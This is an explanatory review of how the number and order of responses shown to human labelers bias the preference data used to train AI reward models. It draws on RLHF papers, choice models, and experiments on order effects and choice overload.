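# How the Number and Order of Options Bias Human Preference Labels for AI

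## How AI preference labels are collected and modelled

A preference label records a person's judgment that one AI output is better than another, or their ranking of several outputs. Developers of chatbots and image generators collect these labels because most people can choose between two answers or pictures, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Developers use the labels to compare finished models and to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

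Each label records a person's judgment of responses shown on a screen. The screen's designer decides how many responses appear together, in what order, and how many such tasks a person does in one sitting. The choice set is all the options a person sees when making one judgment. An order effect, which the AI literature also calls position bias, occurs when the judgment changes because of where or when an option appears. A context effect occurs when the preference between two options changes because of which other options are present. In both cases, the label depends on how the responses were presented as well as on the responses themselves.

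Little is publicly known about how companies lay out these screens. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that how small interface changes affect the people using them is not well studied. The account below therefore relies on research papers, several of them from the companies themselves.

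### From the screen to the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how labels were collected for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor read a prompt, such as an instruction to summarize a news article, and then assessed the model's outputs one at a time. The contractor gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. A second screen then showed the outputs together, and the contractor ranked them from best to worst. The designers encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

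Software then breaks the ranking into pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. Each pair becomes a training example made up of the prompt, the higher-ranked response and the lower-ranked response.

These examples train the reward model, which scores how much people would like a response. In InstructGPT, it is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and one response and returns a single number instead of more text. Training pushes the winner's score above the loser's. In the last stage, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot toward responses with high scores. The labelers' preferences reach the chatbot in this stage only through those scores. The three-part training examples don't record where the winner appeared on the screen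 or which other responses appeared with the pair.

### How many responses labelers have seen

The number of options shown to labelers has changed several times in the history of this method. In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four. They offered four because a labeler has to read the prompt however many options there are, and more options spread out that effort. They asked for a choice instead of a score because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach a model a style of writing, and they used 60,000 for summarization.

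A year later, an overlapping team had switched to pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which labelers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, without having seen the original Reddit post, and then compared two summaries on a 9-point confidence scale. The team cited research favoring comparisons over separate quality scores. It also described two changes meant to improve the data, sending labelers large batches instead of a continuous stream and staying in close contact with them, but did not list the smaller choice set as one of these changes.

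Agreement figures from the two projects give some evidence on whether the number of options mattered. With four options, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, and with their hired labelers 46 percent of the time on Reddit summaries. With two options, Stiennon and colleagues report 73 percent agreement among researchers and 77 percent between labelers and researchers. These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would produce 25 percent agreement with four options and 50 percent with two. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among researchers is nearly the same, at about 0.47 with four options and 0.46 with two, while agreement between labelers and researchers rises from 0.28 to 0.54. The comparison is rough because the projects used different models and summaries, but it is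 more consistent with better labeler training than with a benefit from showing fewer options.

Anthropic also asked people to compare pairs of responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. The worker chose the more helpful one, or in a separate task the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The team picked dialogue because they wanted a task as intuitive and familiar as possible. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated all others as a simple win or loss. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes each data point as a prompt, a pair of responses and a crowdworker's label.

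InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, with the stated aim of collecting comparisons faster. Each ranking yields many pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence because they come from one person judging one set in one sitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in training to prevent overfitting.

Builders of image datasets adopted the ranking format. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rate and then rank four to nine images per prompt, and modelled the rankings as earlier language-model work had done. Its 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs. In *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one annotator ranked each training group of four images. Each of the 107,515 groups yielded six pairs, for a total of 645,090 training comparisons. In the test set, ten people ranked each group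 of nine or ten images, which makes the combined ranking more stable and lets researchers study how much tastes differ.

The published format of this data doesn't show how the labels were collected. Wu and colleagues describe each instance as two images, one prompt and one human choice, although the annotator had ranked at least four images together. Their overview of earlier datasets also lists ImageReward under pairwise comparison. A researcher using such a file could easily assume that an annotator saw only those two images and picked one.

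Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked for ratings instead. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, wrote an opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ones. The highest-rated model then supplied two responses at each following turn. Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for the slider: it encourages subjective answers, it records how much better one response is, and ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that rating is more demanding, which adds noise, and that a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another. They also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly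 to limit fatigue. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, it dropped out and the participant saw fewer than four responses.

In the most recent variant, known as best-worst scaling, participants mark only the best and worst responses instead of ranking them all. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used this format to simplify a survey in which 20 participants each saw 50 prompts with four responses per prompt. Participants were also told to disregard the A-to-D order, so the designers evidently considered an order effect possible.

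| Work | Options in one judgment | What the labeler does | What the judgment yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | Picks the best | One winner over three others |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Compares on a 9-point scale | One pair |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 per turn | Gives a graded preference | One pair, or none if the preference is weakest |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9 | Rates, then ranks | 6 to 36 pairs before allowing for ties |
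| Xu and colleagues | 4 to 9 | Rates, then ranks | Up to 36 pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 in training, 9 or 10 in testing | Ranks | 6 pairs in training, 36 or 45 in testing |
| Kirk and colleagues | Up to 4, then 2 per turn | Rates each on a slider | A score from 1 to 100 for each response |
| Hahm and colleagues | 4 | Marks best and worst | The order of 5 of the 6 pairs |

The designers chose how many responses to show annotators based on cost, effort and the later uses of the data. Their reasons don't include measurements of how that number changes annotators' judgments.

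### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. For pairs the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give response A the score a and response B the score b. Then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Bai and colleagues checked whether the score gaps from their reward models matched people's actual choices at these rates. The match was very good for a model trained only on helpfulness data, and slightly worse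 for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to rankings. It takes its name from R. Duncan Luce, who set out the underlying theory of choice in 1959, and Robin Plackett, who applied the same form to rankings in 1975. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best item of the whole set, removes it, picks the best of what remains, and so on. For three items,

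P(A, then B, then C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

Suppose e^a = 4, e^b = 2 and e^c = 1, so the scores are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The chance that A comes first is 4/7. With A gone, the chance that B beats C is 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 8/21, or 38 percent. The reverse ranking C, B, A has a probability of 1/7 × 2/6, just under 5 percent.

A developer who follows InstructGPT breaks the same ranking into three pairs and applies Bradley-Terry to each. A beats B with probability 4/6, A beats C with 4/5, and B beats C with 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities gives 16/45, or about 36 percent, which differs slightly from the Plackett-Luce figure because separate comparisons can form a circle that is impossible in a ranking, with A over B, B over C and C over A. With these scores, three independent comparisons would form a circle 18 percent of the time.

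Ziegler and colleagues' best-of-four label corresponds to only the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. Their training objective is the exponentiated score of the chosen response divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all four responses.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Both models assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options on the screen. In the worked example, the odds are 4 to 2, or 2 to 1, when only A and B are present. When C is added, the chances of being ranked first are 4/7 for A and 2/7 for B, so the odds are still 2 to 1. They would be the same with nine options, because the sum in the denominator is the same for A and B and cancels out.

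The formulas contain only a score for each response, with no term for its position or for which other responses were shown with it. The reward model has the same limitation in practice, because it takes one prompt and one response at a time and must give that response the same score regardless of the alternatives.

IIA can fail when two options are nearly identical, a standard objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised against Luce's theory in 1960. Suppose people prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and a designer adds a third response almost identical to A. Under Plackett-Luce, both versions of A have the same weight, so B's share of first places falls from 33 to 20 percent. But people who see the two versions as one answer would split A's votes between them, leaving B at 33 percent. Preference data is prone to this problem because developers often draw all the responses in a set from one model,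 and Ziegler and colleagues remark that pairs of similar outputs played a large part in their training.

When IIA fails, no choice of scores can fit the data. Suppose A beats B two times in three when they appear alone, but only half the time when C is present. A developer who pools equal numbers of both kinds of label and fits one pair of scores will estimate that A beats B 58 percent of the time, which is wrong both with and without C.

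### Random error, a lean toward one position, and changed preferences

Two labels on the same pair can disagree for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

Random errors favor neither response. They occur when a labeler misreads a sentence, clicks the wrong button, or guesses because two responses are too close to tell apart. Suppose careful judges would choose A 80 percent of the time, and one label in five is accidentally reversed. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Statisticians call this shift toward 50 percent attenuation. Random errors weaken the recorded preference but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Collecting several labels per pair reduces their effect. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common verdict of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent, though they usually collected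 one label per pair so they could cover more pairs.

A consistent lean toward one position biases labels in one direction, like a bonus added to the score of whichever option appears there. With the same 80 percent preference for A and a half-point bonus for the left side, A wins 87 percent of the time on the left and 71 percent on the right. Collecting more labels with A always on the left only makes the wrong figure more precise. Counterbalancing, which means showing every option equally often in every position, brings the average to 79 percent and so cancels nearly all of the distortion. Layout therefore matters most when position is tied to something else, as when one company's model always appears on the left. Ziegler and colleagues randomized the order when they compared finished models. A swap test, which checks whether the verdict changes when the same pair is shown in both orders,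 can reveal a lean, although a single changed verdict may also be a random slip.

Labelers can have good reason to change their preference between two answers when the other options change. For example, answer A to a question about a medicine may be brief and clear, while answer B is longer and mentions a dangerous interaction. Labelers who see only these two may prefer A, but a third answer that explains how serious the interaction is could reasonably lead them to prefer B. Repetition and counterbalancing do not remove this effect, because it does not come from carelessness or position. Developers can detect it only by having labelers compare the same pair in different choice sets, and must then decide which preference the reward model should learn.

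People also have different preferences. Wu and colleagues say that in most cases they could not tell whether conflicting choices about images came from noise or from different standards of beauty. A dataset with one label per pair offers almost no way to separate these causes.

### Satisficing

Much of the survey research on order effects starts from a theory about how much effort respondents make. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), the social psychologist Jon Krosnick borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" to describe giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of searching for the best one. A thorough respondent interprets the question, searches memory, combines what they recall into a judgment and reports it. In weak satisficing, the respondent takes all of these steps less carefully and may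 choose the first option that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgment, and gives every item the same rating or picks at random. Krosnick argued that satisficing is more likely when the task is harder, and less likely when respondents have greater ability and motivation. The theory links a labeler's effort to both kinds of distortion above, because picking at random produces random error and stopping at the first acceptable option produces primacy, an advantage for options that appear early.

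Preference labeling has several of the conditions Krosnick describes, including long texts, repetitive work and, often, pay by the task. Ziegler and colleagues believe their labelers took a related shortcut, checking whether a summary was copied instead of whether it was accurate. Their instructions penalized inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and copying is quick to check and usually produces accurate sentences. The labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a summary written by a person in 97 percent of cases, and the model trained on such labels learned to copy whole sentences 71 percent of the time. The researchers inferred the shortcut from these results and did not observe the labelers at work. The shortcut did not involve position, but a hurried labeler who reads four responses from top to bottom could take an even simpler one and stop at the first good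 answer.

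## Experiments on the order in which options are shown

Order changes judgments even in tasks that require almost no reading, where people gain little by stopping at the first good answer. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), observed that people comparing two weights judged them differently depending on which one they lifted first. Psychologists call this the time-order error. According to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, researchers have since detected it in hearing, vision and taste.

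### Comparing a stimulus with a memory

In a two-interval forced-choice task, a participant sees or hears two stimuli one after the other and says which was longer or louder, or which interval contained a faint signal. Interval bias means that people do better when the signal falls in one interval than in the other. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analyzed 17 experiments from three laboratories and ran a new one. They found little evidence that the method is free of interval bias, although many researchers had assumed it was.

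Some researchers attribute the bias to guessing. People who can't tell two stimuli apart still have to press a button, and they may tend to press the same one. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) supports this account with data from experiments that let participants say they were undecided. Other researchers think the two stimuli do seem different to participants. In the experiments in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020), some participants judged whether the second stimulus was greater or less than the first, and others judged the first against the second. If the time-order error were only a habit of answering, this change should have altered it, but the change had almost no effect.

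Åke Hellström's own explanation is that people give unequal weight to the two stimuli. In Hellström's model, each stimulus blends with a reference level, which is roughly the typical size of the stimuli a person has met so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the difference a person perceives is

d = [s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)r₁] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)r₂] + b

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the sensations from the first and second stimulus, s₁ and s₂ are their weights, r₁ and r₂ are the reference levels, and b is any bias in answering. If the two stimuli are identical and share one reference level r, the formula reduces to

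d = (s₂ − s₁)(r − ψ) + b

Suppose the reference level is 100, the first stimulus has a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.9. Two identical stimuli of size 120 then seem to be 114 and 118, so the second seems larger. Two stimuli of size 80 seem to be 86 and 82, so the first seems larger. The direction of the order effect therefore depends on whether the pair is above or below what the person is used to. Hellström and colleagues tested this idea by mixing two standard durations in one block of trials, which should move the reference level, and the time-order error moved as the model predicted.

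People usually give the first stimulus less weight because they have to remember it. Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011), in *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, showed nine people a horizontal bar for one second, then a blank screen for one second, then another bar that stayed visible until they said which was longer. In about half the trials the two bars were the same length, which the participants didn't know. With the shortest bars, people called the first one longer about 60 percent of the time. With the longest bars, they did so only 28 percent of the time.

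Ashourian and Loewenstein explain the pattern as a sensible way of using an uncertain memory. Someone who had forgotten the first bar could do no better than compare the second with a typical bar, and would call the first one longer whenever the second was shorter than usual. Someone with a hazy memory of the first bar does the same to a lesser degree. If so, worse memory should produce a larger bias. In another experiment, they flashed four colors between the bars in half the trials and asked participants to recall one of them. In those trials, participants judged the bars less accurately and showed a larger bias. Longer delays can have a similar effect. In *Visual short-term memory for crossed and uncrossed binocular disparities*, people compared the depth of two stimuli, and their judgments shifted systematically as the delay between the stimuli increased.

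The same mechanism can produce opposite results in experiments that look almost identical. In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014) asked people which of two tones was higher. One tone was always a 1,000 Hz reference. When the other tone could be higher or lower, participants were right 84 percent of the time if the reference came first and 76 percent if it came second. When the other tone was always higher, the two percentages were swapped.

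Raviv and colleagues attribute the reversal to people remembering a tone as closer to the average of the tones they have already heard. In the first version, that average is close to the reference, so a remembered reference barely shifts, but any other remembered tone shifts toward the reference and becomes harder to tell from it. In the second version, the average is higher than the reference, so a remembered reference shifts up toward the tone it must be distinguished from.

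*The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* notes that there is no direct evidence that the memory of the first stimulus actually shifts toward the average of earlier ones, and that people may instead use the average on some trials and their actual memory on others. Researchers also disagree about whether the second stimulus needs its own weight. Hellström's model includes one, which allows for cases where people give more weight to the first stimulus. Hellström and colleagues report such cases with very short intervals, but Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, found none in four experiments with 160 observers, using short and long durations and gaps. Their results fit a simpler model in which only the first stimulus blends with earlier ones. Under either model, the order effect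 depends on what came before the pair as well as on the pair itself.

### Choosing a favorite wine

*Order in Choice* (Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, 2009) studied which option people like best, rather than how they judge length or pitch. The researchers told 142 students and local residents in Ontario that they would taste different wines of one grape variety. Each person tasted two to five samples, with about 25 seconds for each and 10 seconds between them, and then named a favorite. All the samples a person tasted were the same wine, so if people chose some positions more often than others, the difference came from order.

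The first wine had an advantage at every set size. With two samples, about 70 percent of people chose it. With four or five samples, the last wine also had an advantage over the two or three just before it. This late advantage appeared only among the half of the tasters who scored higher on a wine-knowledge questionnaire, about 30 percent of whom chose the last wine in the longer sequences. In sets of two and three, the first wine's advantage was also larger among these tasters than among the less knowledgeable ones. There were only 13 to 21 knowledgeable tasters at each set size, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall pattern.

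Mantonakis and colleagues propose that people keep a current favorite and compare each new wine with it. In the simplest version, the current favorite wins each comparison 70 percent of the time. To be the final choice, the first wine must win every comparison, while the last has to win only one. This rule gives each wine the following chance of being the final choice.

| Samples | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
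|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The habit of sticking with the current favorite can therefore produce both primacy and recency. To match their data closely, Mantonakis and colleagues had to assume that later favorites are harder to dislodge. They also suggest that less knowledgeable tasters compared the wines less vigorously as the number of samples to remember grew, which would explain why these tasters gave the last wine no advantage. The model still predicts a small advantage for the last wine among knowledgeable tasters who try three wines, but none appeared. Because the researchers chose these assumptions after seeing the results, the close fit supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

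The table implies that the early advantage should fade in longer sequences. Canic and Pachur (2014) simulated the model in *Serial-position effects in preference construction* and found a sizeable early advantage only in fairly short sequences or when people were very reluctant to change their favorite. Consistent with this, *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues) examined records of 136 real tastings of seven whiskies and found higher ratings for the last one. But these were ordinary tastings of different whiskies, so some of the advantage could come from which whisky the organizers chose to serve last.

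### Lists that people read and lists that they hear

The order of options can also affect how people answer survey questions with fixed answers. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) proposed that the direction of the effect depends on whether people see the options or hear them.

People usually read a printed list from the top. The first items set a standard for the rest and get more thought, much of it spent finding reasons to choose them. People are still thinking about these items when they reach the later ones. Satisficing adds to the effect, so Krosnick and Alwin expected primacy when people read a list. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before it, and the longest pause comes after the last. People have the most time to think about that option and can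 still remember it easily, so the expected result is recency.

Krosnick and Alwin tested the first prediction in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds of the sample saw the list in the standard order, and the rest saw it in reverse order.

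| Quality | Place in standard order | Chosen in standard order | Chosen in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Sound judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Considerate | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Seven of the 13 qualities were significantly more popular when they appeared near the top of the card, while the popularity of those in the middle changed little. Reversing the card dropped good manners from fifth place to eleventh and raised considerateness from sixth to third. When interviewers then asked for the three least desirable qualities, order had almost no effect. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people by then knew the list and had three fewer items to consider.

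The survey did not assign people to the two orders purely at random, and those who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. They also found that the effect was generally stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, as satisficing theory predicts. The main dimension behind people's answers, which runs from valuing obedience to valuing independent judgment, was the same in both versions. Order changed how often people chose each quality but not what their choices indicated about their values, which is reassuring for anyone who models such data.

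Evidence for the second prediction came later, on a much larger scale. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each experiment, half the respondents heard two answers in one order and the rest heard them in the opposite order. On average, an answer gained 2.2 percentage points when it came last. The last answer had a statistically significant advantage in 19 percent of the experiments and the first answer in fewer than 2 percent, so most questions showed no clear effect.

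Recency also depended on the question's wording. It was strongest when the wording led people to wait for all the options, as in "Which of the following". It was about 1.5 points weaker when the question seemed complete before people heard the options, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Holbrook and colleagues think some people start forming an answer as soon as the first sentence ends, and then accept the first option that matches it. If so, hearing a list leads to recency mainly because it delays when people start thinking.

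The prediction for lists that people read has some support outside opinion surveys. In *Do panellists donkey vote in sensory Choose-All-That-Apply questions?*, Castura (2009) studied tasters who ticked words on a screen to describe a product. Words in first position gained between 2.6 and 5.9 percentage points, depending on whether they described flavor, texture or appearance. Some researchers did not consider the contrast between reading and hearing settled. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) wrote that researchers had not specified well when each effect should appear and that many of the findings seemed inconsistent. The telephone experiments address part of this complaint, but they tested only spoken questions with two options, so they cannot show that the same questions would have produced primacy on paper.

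### Updating an opinion as evidence arrives

The experiments described so far concern a choice among separate options. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992) is instead about how a person forms a single opinion from several pieces of evidence. A reader does something similar when judging one long answer that has both strengths and errors.

In their model the person holds a current belief and adjusts it with each new piece of evidence:

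new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

For evidence that counts for or against a claim, the reference point is zero, and the evidence's weight depends on how strongly the person already believes the claim. Negative evidence has more effect on someone who strongly believes it, because there is more belief to lose, and positive evidence has more effect on someone who doubts it.

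Suppose a belief runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A favorable piece of evidence closes half the distance to 1, and an unfavorable piece removes half the current belief. If the favorable piece comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the unfavorable piece comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later piece has the larger effect in both cases. But if both pieces are favorable, and one closes half the remaining distance to 1 while the other closes a fifth, belief ends at 0.8 in either order.

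The model therefore predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points one way, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) summarize it in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. These predictions apply when people revise their opinion after each piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people wait until the end to judge a short series of simple items, because people then use the first item as an anchor and adjust it once for all the rest. If the items are complex, people are likely to revise as they go even when not asked to, which again produces recency. For very long series, the model predicts primacy because people become less responsive to new evidence.

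Later experiments support the prediction for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the pieces of evidence conflicted, even after participants were trained. According to a review of earlier experiments in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, people usually show recency when they judge soon after the last item, but tend to show primacy after a long enough delay.

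### Close options and weak opinions

In one sense, order matters most when the options are close in quality, because even a constant bias changes more verdicts then. Suppose the option on the left receives a half-point bonus in a Bradley-Terry model. If people are otherwise evenly split between two responses, 62 percent choose a given response when it is on the left and 38 percent when it is on the right, a gap of 24 percentage points. If 95 percent would otherwise prefer it, the shares are 97 and 92 percent, a gap of only 5 percentage points. The guessing account of interval bias is the stronger claim that the bias operates only when people are undecided.

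It is much less clear whether the underlying bias itself is larger when options are closer in quality. The wine experiment shows how much order can influence a choice among identical options, but it had no comparison group tasting wines of different quality. In Canic and Pachur's simulations, varying the options' quality reduced recency, as would be expected if closeness increased the bias, but it also increased primacy. In the belief-updating experiments, recency was larger when conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value, which is the opposite of the expected pattern, although pieces of evidence about one thing are not the same as rival options.

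Honesty was the most popular quality on Krosnick and Alwin's card in both orders, and its share also changed by the most percentage points, partly because shares near 50 percent have the most room to move. Measured by odds, however, honesty was less sensitive to order than the less popular "good manners" and "good student". Its odds of being chosen doubled when it was near the top of the card, while the odds for the other two roughly tripled.

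The claim about firm views has only indirect support, because none of these experiments compared people with strong and weak opinions on the same question. The surveys used education as a sign of how easily people could work through a question, so their results concern the difficulty of the task more than the firmness of opinions. In Holbrook and colleagues' data, the recency effect averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 points among those with at least some college. Harder wording made the effect larger, mainly among people with less education.

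Expertise does not reliably reduce order effects. Knowledgeable wine tasters showed more of them than other tasters, though the samples were identical, so knowledge could not have helped them find a best wine. The dishes in a televised baking contest did differ, and *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that professional judges still favored the first dish they tasted blind. Order seems to change more verdicts when options are close, and difficult questions often make the effect worse, but skilled judges and clear favorites are not necessarily immune.

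### What carries over to two long texts

A labeler comparing two AI responses usually has both on the screen, but may still rely on memory if each is several hundred words long. Krosnick and Alwin considered memory irrelevant when people can see all the options, which is reasonable for a card with 13 short phrases but less convincing for responses this long. Reading the second response occupies the labeler's attention, much as the colors did in the bar experiment. By the end, they are comparing it with a memory of the first response unless they reread the first, which a hurried labeler may not do.

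The theories make different predictions about which response should benefit. Satisficing and the account of printed lists both predict an advantage for the response that people read first. Hogarth and Einhorn's model can predict an advantage for the second. If a good first response counts as evidence that it is the better one, and a good second response counts against that, the evidence is mixed and complex, which should favor the second. The wine model predicts an advantage for the first of two options, and a growing chance that the last option overtakes the first as the set gets larger. All of these predictions concern reading order, so they apply to left and right, or top and bottom, only if labelers read the responses in the order the designer expects.

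The sizes of these effects don't carry over to labeling AI responses. The 70-30 split between identical wines, the 17-point change on a list of 13 qualities and the 2-point change in telephone polls come from very different tasks, none of which involved reading long texts. Some of the causes don't apply either. A first sip can dull the palate for the next one, and a telephone interviewer controls how long people can think about each option. Someone reading AI responses controls their own pace, and can find a factual error in the second response that decides their choice regardless of order.

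The psychophysical work suggests that a check for position bias could fail because opposite biases cancel out. In the version of Raviv and colleagues' experiment where the second tone could be higher or lower than the reference, accuracy changed by eight points depending on which tone came first. Yet participants called the first tone higher in 49 percent of trials, because their biases in different kinds of pair canceled out. A researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that order made no difference. Something similar could happen with preference labels if, for example, labelers favored the earlier of two poor responses and the later of two good ones. The earlier response would win about half the time overall, and only a swap test on the same pairs, with the results separated by quality, would reveal the problem.

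## Experiments on how many options are shown

Adding a response to a labeling screen gives people more to read, more comparisons to make and a new standard for judging the other responses. Most experiments on the number of options come from consumer psychology and study choice overload, in which people with more options become less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose. A smaller number of economics studies measure how erratic choices become, which is closer to what a developer needs to know about preference labels.

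### Choice overload, from jams to charities

The best-known experiment appears in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller display. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that the two displays may have attracted different kinds of shopper. Among all shoppers, including those who didn't stop, 2 percent bought a jam when there were 24 on display and 12 percent did when there were 6. In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7, compared with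 6.3 for people who chose from 6.

Benjamin Scheibehenne later repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket and found practically no difference. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average difference between small and large sets was 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive numbers mean overload. Individual results ranged from −1.89 to 1.21, although both extremes came from groups of about 20 people. Published articles reported more overload than unpublished work, and people who already knew the products or had clear preferences did better with more options.

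Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, argue that the average effect is near zero because having more options helps some people and hurts others. In 99 observations covering 7,202 people, they found more overload when the task was difficult, the options were hard to compare, people were unsure what they wanted, or people were trying to minimize effort. After they accounted for these four factors, the overall effect of the number of options was statistically significant.

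Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, suggest why such similar experiments disagree. They assume that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a best number and then falls, and that the best number varies. If it is 10 for people who don't know a product and 20 for people who do, an experiment that compares 6 options with 24 will find overload in the first group, while the second group will be more satisfied with 24. An experiment that compares 2 with 6 will find that both groups prefer the larger set.

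Zhang and Xu tested this idea by looking at how much results vary among experiments that offered similar numbers of options. If people differed only in how strongly they reacted to the number of options, results would vary least around the best number, where everyone's curve of results against number of options is flat. If the best number varies, results should vary most there. The existing experiments fit the second pattern, so choice overload is probably real, but it doesn't begin at any single number of options.

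A recent University of Cambridge experiment suggests the opposite problem, too little choice. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave people in Britain real money to keep or donate, and showed them either 5 or 40 local charities. The longer list raised donations by about 5 tokens out of 100, although the researchers' registered hypothesis was that it would reduce them. Letting people give to several charities instead of one raised donations by a further 16 tokens. After seeing the results, the researchers interpreted them as evidence of choice deprivation.

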